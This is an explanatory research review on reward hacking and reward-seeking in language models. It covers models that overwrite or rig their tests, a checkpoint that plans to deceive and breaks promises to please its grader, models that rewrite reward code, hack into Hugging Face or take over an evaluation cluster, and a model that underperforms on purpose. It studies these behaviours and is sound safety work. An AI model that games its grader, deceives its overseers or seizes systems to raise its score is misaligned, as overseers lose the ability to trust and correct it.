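Outside researchers have looked for similar signals in models whose weights anyone can download. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions.

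The researchers found a direction in the models' activity by comparing averages over simple, artificial code examples. To see what it represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in real use, and another was about a program that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. The direction therefore seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure.

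Goodfire says that probes for this signal catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. If the probes transfer from toy examples to realistic tasks, they are less likely to have just learned the quirks of a few programs. But the passages about computers and maps describe cheating by someone else, so the signal may not be about the model's own grader. Goodfire also counts reasoning about hidden tests as hacking, so a probe that detected only the topic of testing would do fairly well. A fairer evaluation would compare attempts that discuss the tests equally often but differ in whether they exploit them.

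In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) could identify hacking more clearly because they created the opportunity for it. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems and let the models overwrite the tests that graded them, but never suggested it. A program received 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. At first, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that their own solutions failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 training steps, they began rewriting the tests again, this time so that the tests always passed.

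Wu and Tang measured three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They used 60 pairs to find a direction and the other 20 to test it. For all three concepts, the intended sentence scored higher along the direction in every test pair. The directions barely changed during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between each direction before and after.

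As the models learned to hack, their shortcut scores rose closely in step with the hacking rate, while the scores stayed flat in models that couldn't overwrite the tests. Deception rose only slightly, and evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama.

In one of the shortcut pairs, both sentences mention that a metric rewards closing support tickets, but one proposes closing tickets without fixing anything and the other proposes fixing the problem. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, including the metric and what it rewards, and leaves the choice to exploit the metric. The direction that best tracked hacking therefore doesn't represent a grader or a belief about the grader's standards. Evaluation awareness, the direction closest to the concept of a grader, did not reliably track hacking. So a model can learn to exploit its grader without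 any clear sign that it represents one, because training strengthens whatever behavior happened to score well. Larger models with a long history of graded training may be different, as the results for Mythos 5 suggest.

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score to alter the training reward. They expressed each attempt's score as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average of its group, and multiplied the reward of above-average attempts by

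$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 2, an attempt that earned 3.5 and scored one standard deviation above average counts as about −1.6, so the method turns the reward for suspicious attempts into a punishment. With $\alpha$ at 1, the same attempt still counts as +0.9, and the method did little to stop the hacking. For comparison, the researchers tried removing the shortcut direction from the model's activity as it wrote its attempts.

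| Training method | Phi: hacked the tests | Phi: solved the problem | Llama: hacked the tests | Llama: solved the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Reward changed, with $\alpha$ = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang let the models overwrite the tests when measuring hacking, but not when measuring problem-solving. The results suggest that the shortcut score separates hacks from honest attempts well enough to be useful in training. But Wu and Tang describe taking the score from the last token of the prompt, before the attempt begins. Every attempt at a problem shares that token, so all would have the same score and none would be above average. The method can work only if the scores came from the attempts themselves or if each group mixed several problems.

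### Looking for an estimate of the score

None of these experiments shows that a model estimates the reward its grader will give. Value neurons aren't evidence of this either, because Xu and colleagues used correctness as the reward. Wu and Tang's programming problems could separate success at the task from the score. The table assumes that every program compiles and that the model can still overwrite the tests.

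| Attempt | Reward | Problem solved? | Expected shortcut score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution, original tests | 3.5 | Yes | Low |
| Wrong solution, original tests | 0.5 | No | Low |
| Wrong solution, new tests that it fails | 0.5 | No | High |
| Wrong solution, new tests that always pass | 3.5 | No | High |

An estimate of the grader's reward should be high for correct solutions and successful hacks, and low for wrong solutions and failed hacks. A signal for solving the problem would be high only for correct solutions, while a signal for shortcuts would be high for both kinds of hack. The researcher would measure activity at the end of each attempt, before the tests run, and repeat the comparison in the model from before this training. If the earlier model shows the same pattern, the signal may only reflect an understanding of what the code does, which is enough to predict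 that the tests will pass.

Changing the grader would then show whether the signal depends on what the model learned in training. Suppose the researchers protect the original tests, so that overwriting them no longer has an effect, but leave the prompt as it was. A hack that used to earn 3.5 now earns only 0.5. An estimate learned from the old grader should stay high at first and fall only as the model trains with the new one. Until it falls, the estimate would be too high, and if the model is using it, the model should keep rewriting the tests even though the rewrites no longer count.

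## Does representing reward lead a model to seek it or tamper with it?

Even if a model did estimate the reward its grader will give, it might not try to get that reward. People who worry about reward representations usually fear that the model will come to seek the reward and eventually seize control of whatever produces it. Getting to that outcome takes four steps, and evidence for one step isn't evidence for the next.

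The learner driver could take the same four steps. She may know that examiners look for mirror checks, and she may check her mirrors more often as a result. She may check them when she should be watching a child at the edge of the road. Finally, she may offer the examiner a bribe, which few learners would do, although many check their mirrors for the examiner's benefit.

| Step | What it needs beyond the step before | Example in a coding model |
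| --- | --- | --- |
| The model represents reward | – | Its activity separates programs that will pass the grader's tests from programs that won't |
| Its behavior depends on that representation | Later processing uses the signal | It revises a program when the signal is low |
| It pursues reward when this conflicts with the task | The signal outweighs what the user or developer wants | It prints the expected answers instead of fixing the fault |
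| It would take over the signal if it could | It cares about the score apart from what the score measures, and sees a way to change it | It edits the file that stores its score |

A model could stop at the second step, using its information about a grader only to settle things the user left open, such as where to put comments. The fourth step also differs in kind from the third. A model that seeks its grader's approval may have no reason to edit the score, just as a student who wants her teacher's good opinion gains nothing by forging a report card.

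A model can also learn to tamper without the earlier steps. Wu and Tang trained small models that learned to overwrite their tests but showed no clear sign of representing a grader. A habit like this does damage, but it should mostly appear in situations similar to those where it was rewarded. A model that pursued the score could look for a new method wherever the old one failed.

### Levers and counters

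The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments with electrodes in the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. Some rats pressed it hundreds of times an hour. They got the effect of the current without first having to find food or water.

Researchers who study reward tampering ask whether an artificial agent would do something similar. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each dirty tile it cleans, and the room has 20 dirty tiles. The robot can also reach the counter that records its points and set it to 1,000. What it does depends on which of two sums it tries to make as large as possible:

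$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r_t\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the number of points the counter adds at step $t$, and $R(s_t)$ is the number the original rule would give for what really happened. A robot that maximizes the first sum sets the counter, because that gives 1,000 and cleaning the floor gives only 20. In the second sum, cleaning still gives 20 but setting the counter gives 0, so a robot that maximizes this sum cleans the floor.

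While the counter is out of reach, both robots clean 20 tiles and earn 20 points, so training doesn't favor either one. The first robot would also have a reason to stop anyone from resetting the counter, which makes wireheading a safety problem and not just a failure to clean.

For a language model, the electrode might correspond to either the external score or an internal value signal. A model with access to files and commands may be able to change the score. The internal signal is closer to what Olds and Milner stimulated, but a model has no ordinary way to set its own internal activity. A model also doesn't receive its reward while it works, so it couldn't detect any effect of changing the score unless it read the score back. It would have to tamper because of a belief about the score, without the immediate feedback that kept the rats pressing the lever.

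The rat experiments are also weaker evidence for the fourth step than they seem. The experimenters built the lever, and the rats discovered its effect by pressing it. No rat worked out where its reward came from and planned to capture it. The pressing may not show that the current felt good either, since there is evidence that wanting can occur without pleasure.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from language models (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The researchers trained assistants on a series of tasks that could be gamed, at first through flattery. In a small share of later attempts, the assistants rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which training had never taught them to do. The result shows that tampering can follow from training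 that rewards milder kinds of gaming, but not that representing reward is enough to make a model tamper.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that the wireheading story is based on a misunderstanding of what reward does. In training, reward strengthens whatever processes led to the rewarded behavior, but nothing in the procedure makes reward itself the goal. An agent rewarded for solving mazes may end up wanting to solve mazes, or it may end up with habits that solve them.

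Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which earned a perfect score even though it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

Turner's argument also applies to tampering. The simple training update described earlier depends only on responses the model produced. If a model would tamper once in a billion attempts and training consists of a million, the chance that it ever tampers is about 0.1%. Training would then almost certainly never reward tampering directly, however large the reward would have been. A more capable agent might foresee the effects of tampering, but this could lead it to avoid tampering. If it cares about clean floors, it can expect that a reward counter stuck at 1,000 would train it to stop cleaning them.

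Turner's argument shows that reward needn't become a model's goal, but not how often it will. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to push models toward making reward their goal, because tracking the grader's criteria helps a model score well under almost any reward function. A habit such as adding error messages helps with some tasks, while working out what the grader will check can help with nearly all of them.

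A language model also learns about graders during pretraining, so it doesn't have to reach this question by luck, and the chance that the question comes up is far higher than one in a billion.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by researchers who worked on the same paper, adds that reward seeking may be hard to remove. Developers can't use reward to teach a model not to seek reward, because whenever the model thinks the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants another, and is right about the grader, training reinforces doing what the grader rewards.

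Reward hacking alone does not settle the dispute, because a model can exploit its grader without reasoning about reward. Meinke, who supervised the work by Højmark and colleagues, distinguishes four cases in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026).

| | Doesn't reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts as intended | Solves the coding task | Could fake the test results, but expects a grader to catch it |
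| Exploits the grading | A boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect points | Fakes the test results because this would score higher |

The boat fits Turner's account well, since the agent steering it had no concept of a grader. The top-right case is the hardest to detect because the model behaves the same way in the case beside it.

Later discussion has brought the two sides somewhat closer. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work, but probably not much beyond that. The commenter also thinks that if the trend continues, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons a pure reward optimizer would.

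### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research set out to measure the third step. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave the same way. To tell them apart, a researcher has to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

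The simplest way to make a model believe that a grader rewards something is to say so in the prompt, and this sometimes works. A shorter account of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a version of o3 from late in its training that, like Claude Opus 4.6, ignored a request for an odd number because a note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

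Often, though, a model won't believe such a note, or will recognize it as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. The choice alone would have looked like loyalty to users.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. For each false claim, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and meeting transcripts, from a fictional world in which the claim was true. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred but never how AI models responded, because the model under study could have imitated that response.

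Changing a single belief turned out not to be enough to identify whom a model is trying to please. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

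So each copy of a model learned two opposing preferences, and a second copy learned the reverse.

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer | A model that follows the grader writes | A model that follows users writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | comprehensions | loops | comprehensions | loops |
| Second copy | loops | comprehensions | loops | comprehensions |

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

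$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, here comprehensions. In the first copy, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second copy, their preferences are swapped. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both and writes comprehensions out of habit has a gap of zero.

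A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move far, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates in the two copies. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as much as a rise from 98% to about 98.7%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

### Models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor when users wanted the opposite.

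The user-pleasing version was the exception on the other three sets of coding tasks, where it leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and separate checks showed that this version had learned its loyalty least well. Their explanation is reasonable, and the results for the leadership-pleasing version show that the method doesn't always find a lean toward the grader. But the check was weakest for the user-pleasing version, which is unfortunate because serving users is the main alternative to reward-seeking.

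In a second check, Højmark and colleagues used two models they hadn't trained. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained both on coding tasks with RLVR, and both had learned to alter the tests that graded them. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions, averaged over the three parties they compared with the grader.

| Model | Original | After learning to hack its tests |
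| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The synthetic documents didn't mention altering tests, and altering tests is unrelated to comprehensions, so the increase suggests that the models had learned something more general than one trick. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi had. Kimi's gap may be smaller partly because the documents were all about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company.

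### What happened as o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a coding-style feature (out of three), a direction for that feature (out of two), and a pair of parties drawn from four: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

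The average gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. The evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues argue that the difference between the pairings shows that the model became more sensitive to the grader in particular. Later checkpoints might instead just absorb the documents better. The flat lines for the other pairings don't rule this out by themselves, because if a checkpoint absorbed everything twice as well, every gap might double, but a gap close to zero would still be close to zero. The researchers examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change.

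The most striking results come from a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The researchers used two copies of each checkpoint. They gave one copy documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and gave the other copy documents in which these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

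| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by almost 70 at the late one. The effect was also small early and large late in a second task, where the model comes under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

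After learning that the grader rewards finishing, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. It did so about as often before it saw any documents, so learning this didn't make it less honest. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward finished work. It became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, and the researchers suspect this is because so much text about honesty brought honesty to mind.

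These results are good evidence for the third step in this model. The first copy of the late checkpoint broke its promise even though its documents made clear that the leadership wanted honesty. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled the leadership's view of broken promises, reasoned that its answers usually had to pass tests, and explicitly planned the deception.

The results don't show the fourth step, because the model did what it expected the grader to reward and didn't tamper with the grader. On other tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, checkpoints from the same run often searched for the grading program and read it. This could be preparation for tampering, but a model that was only trying to learn how it would be graded would also read the program.

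Those other tests also show why a model's written reasoning isn't enough. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

### Limits, and an attempt on another model

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from one run of one model. The tasks were mostly short, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers add before release. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the paper, expects safety training to strengthen the influence of the leadership's preferences. The commenter also notes that a firm policy on quotation marks is odd for a company's leaders, which may have made their preferences less persuasive.

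Safety training could also hide the tendency without removing it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant calls this the biggest open question and thinks the evidence so far shows that later training has "definitely not completely undone" the tendency.

The researchers also draw conclusions about a model from copies they have altered, and the documents used to alter them may change more than the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an experiment in which researchers taught Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a test would lead its developers to erase some of its abilities, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model sometimes underperformed, but because it believed that the erasure had already happened and that it was no longer able to do well.

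Models also don't always use what the documents taught them. Some could state the grader's preferences when asked but didn't recall them during a harder task. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the training and the documents many times to get reliable results. They warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but the effect didn't replicate. The result is useful because anyone can inspect the checkpoints, and vigji also released the documents, code and outputs.

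There are several possible reasons for the difference. Olmo's RLVR may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, so that Olmo after RLVR would resemble the early o3 checkpoint. Olmo's graders may also have conflicted less often with what its developers wanted, so training seldom taught it to choose between the two. The method may have failed, either because Olmo didn't recall the documents during the tasks or because it didn't connect the grader described in them with anything in its own training. Or the growth in o3 may have been specific to that run.

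RLVR does seem to affect how Olmo models write about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites a comparison of Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RLVR and mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often. This is compatible with vigji's result, because noticing a test belongs to the first step and siding with the grader belongs to the third.

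A positive control would help explain the null result. A researcher could train Olmo to overwrite its tests, as Redwood did with gpt-oss-120b, and then apply the same documents. If the gap grew, that would show the method works on Olmo, and the original null result would probably mean that ordinary RLVR hadn't made it a reward-seeker. If the gap stayed at zero even though the model plainly exploited its grader, the original null result would be weak evidence about Olmo.

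### Reward as an end or a means

A model may seek its grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal. For example, a model with a goal its developers would reject might score well so that training doesn't change that goal. The contrastive gap is the same in both cases, because both models do what they predict the grader will reward. The second kind of model is more dangerous because it has no reason to keep behaving well once the grader can no longer affect it.

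*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests separating them by changing what the model believes about the grader's power, rather than what it believes the grader prefers. For instance, the documents could say that developers record the scores but never use them to train the model or to decide whether to release it.

| What the model is after | Scores affect nothing | Scores affect release but not training |
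| --- | --- | --- |
| The score itself | Still favors the grader | Still favors the grader |
| Protecting another goal from training | Stops favoring the grader | Stops favoring the grader |
| Being the version that developers release | Stops favoring the grader | Still favors the grader |

The last row is an example of what some researchers call fitness-seeking. In evolutionary biology, fitness means success at surviving and reproducing. For an AI model, it means success at being selected, whether by a training update or by a developer who picks which version to release. A reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. Another kind might seek only to do well on the tests that decide its release, and ignore any training score that doesn't affect them.

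Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" or "grader-sycophancy", because a model may not be considering training reward at all. It may instead act to please an imagined overseer. This tendency is broader than seeking the number used in training, and a model could have it in ordinary use, when no grader exists.

The list of open problems takes the view that current models mostly seek approval as an end in itself. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a participant recalls that people often found o3's reasoning less worrying because they took the model to be seeking only the reward for the current task. The participant thinks nobody can yet tell whether that is true, because a model with a long-term goal might find that pursuing reward served that goal well, and so would not need to mention the goal in its reasoning. The framework in Apollo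 Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) could help here, because it measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

A model can also think carefully about reward without wanting more of it. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and in others it asked for a negative reward or for developers to exclude its output from training. A model that valued reward as an end would be unlikely to ask for less of it. This model seems to have treated reward as a means of influencing training, so it represented reward in some detail but didn't simply seek it.

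Asking openly for a negative reward is not tampering, because the developers still decide what reward to give. But a model that cares how training changes it could have a motive to interfere with training, and might do so by lowering its reward. A search for models that inflate their scores would miss this kind of tampering.

### A model that sets its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own reward. After each answer, the model had to name a reward from 0 to 9, which was then used in training. The prompts were mostly questions about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings, along with moral dilemmas. In half of the 60 training runs, Zhong told the model, when asking for the reward, that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked what reward the model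 would give its response.

The runs produced very different behaviors. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, one kind wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one began announcing "a full Band 10/10" for its own work. The last behavior looks like reward-seeking, but training could have produced it even if the model did not seek reward.

Zhong trained the model with GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in a group of 16 answers to the same prompt. Suppose 15 answers get a 7, and one that happens to praise itself gets a 9. The average is 7.125, so the self-praising answer is 1.875 above it and each of the others is 0.125 below. Training then makes self-praise more likely. Turner described this process, in which reward strengthens whatever came before it. If the model gave all 16 answers a 9, none would be above average, so the ratings would not change the model.

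High ratings alone don't show much either. The model already tended to rate its own answers highly before any of this training. When Zhong asked it to grade them, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were a 9. The training also rewarded the rating reply only for containing a valid number, so it put no direct pressure on the model to choose a high one.

Most importantly, tampering means changing a score that someone else is supposed to control, and the developer had asked the model to set this one. A few changes to the experiment would show whether the model was seeking reward.

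| Change | A model that seeks reward | A model that is generous or has a habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say that 0 now gives the most reward and 9 the least | Names 0 | Still names 9 |
| Ask for two ratings and say that only the second counts | Inflates the second | Inflates both |
| Have a strict grader set the score, and leave the score file open to editing | Edits the file | Leaves it alone |
| Move the score to a different file | Looks for the new file | Edits the old file, if it edits anything |

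The first two changes test whether the model's ratings depend on what it believes about reward. Only the last two test for tampering, and they would be more convincing if the model had never been trained on such files. They would also need a control where the file holds something unrelated, because some models edit any file they find.

Meinke thinks that evidence of this kind already exists. He points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to a takeover of an internal cluster used for evaluations. He says the models arrived at these actions by reasoning about how to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded the actions, so habit is a poor explanation. If he is right, these models went well beyond the third step, because they took control of systems around a test to raise their score. That still isn't the same as wanting to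 hold on to the score forever, as the first cleaning robot would.

### What would an internal signal add?

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader and observed their behavior. For internal evidence, they relied on other work, such as Anthropic's finding that steering against grader-related activity lowers reward. Their method can show that behavior depends on these beliefs, but not where the model holds them.

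Combining the two approaches would make both stronger. The two copies of each model share a starting point and differ mainly in what they believe about the grader and one other party. A researcher could look for a direction in their activity that represents the grader's preference. Activity along it should have opposite signs in the copy whose grader rewards honesty and the copy whose grader rewards finishing. The researcher could then swap that activity between the copies during the promise task. If the beliefs about the grader cause the difference in behavior, the copy that kept its promises should start to break them. If nothing changes, the documents may have altered the model in some other way.

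An internal measure could also remove the need to retrain the model. Once researchers have found the direction in altered copies, they could look for it in the original model during ordinary work and check whether it becomes active when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants. That would address the worry that the copies don't represent the original well.

How much such a finding should change anyone's mind depends on what the signal represents. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a model is as likely to be a reward-seeker as not. The invented rates in this table show how the reasoning works.

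| Signal | Found in reward-seekers | Found in other models | Chance of reward-seeking if found | Chance if not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success at the task | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Belief about the grader that guides choices, unreliable tool | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Belief about the grader that guides choices, reliable tool | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

Finding that a model represents an estimate of its own success is very weak evidence that it seeks reward, because any capable model has a use for such an estimate. Finding a belief about the grader that overrides the user's wishes would be much stronger evidence, because a model that serves its users has little use for such a belief.

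Failing to find a signal is reassuring only if the search would have detected one. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders missed the concept of a grader in several cases where its other tools detected it. A belief about reward may also be absent most of the time, since a model doesn't need to keep an estimate of reward if it can work out what a grader rewards when a task looks like a test. A search through ordinary conversations could therefore find nothing in a model that breaks its promises in coding tasks. If tampering has become a habit, the model may do it without any belief about reward.
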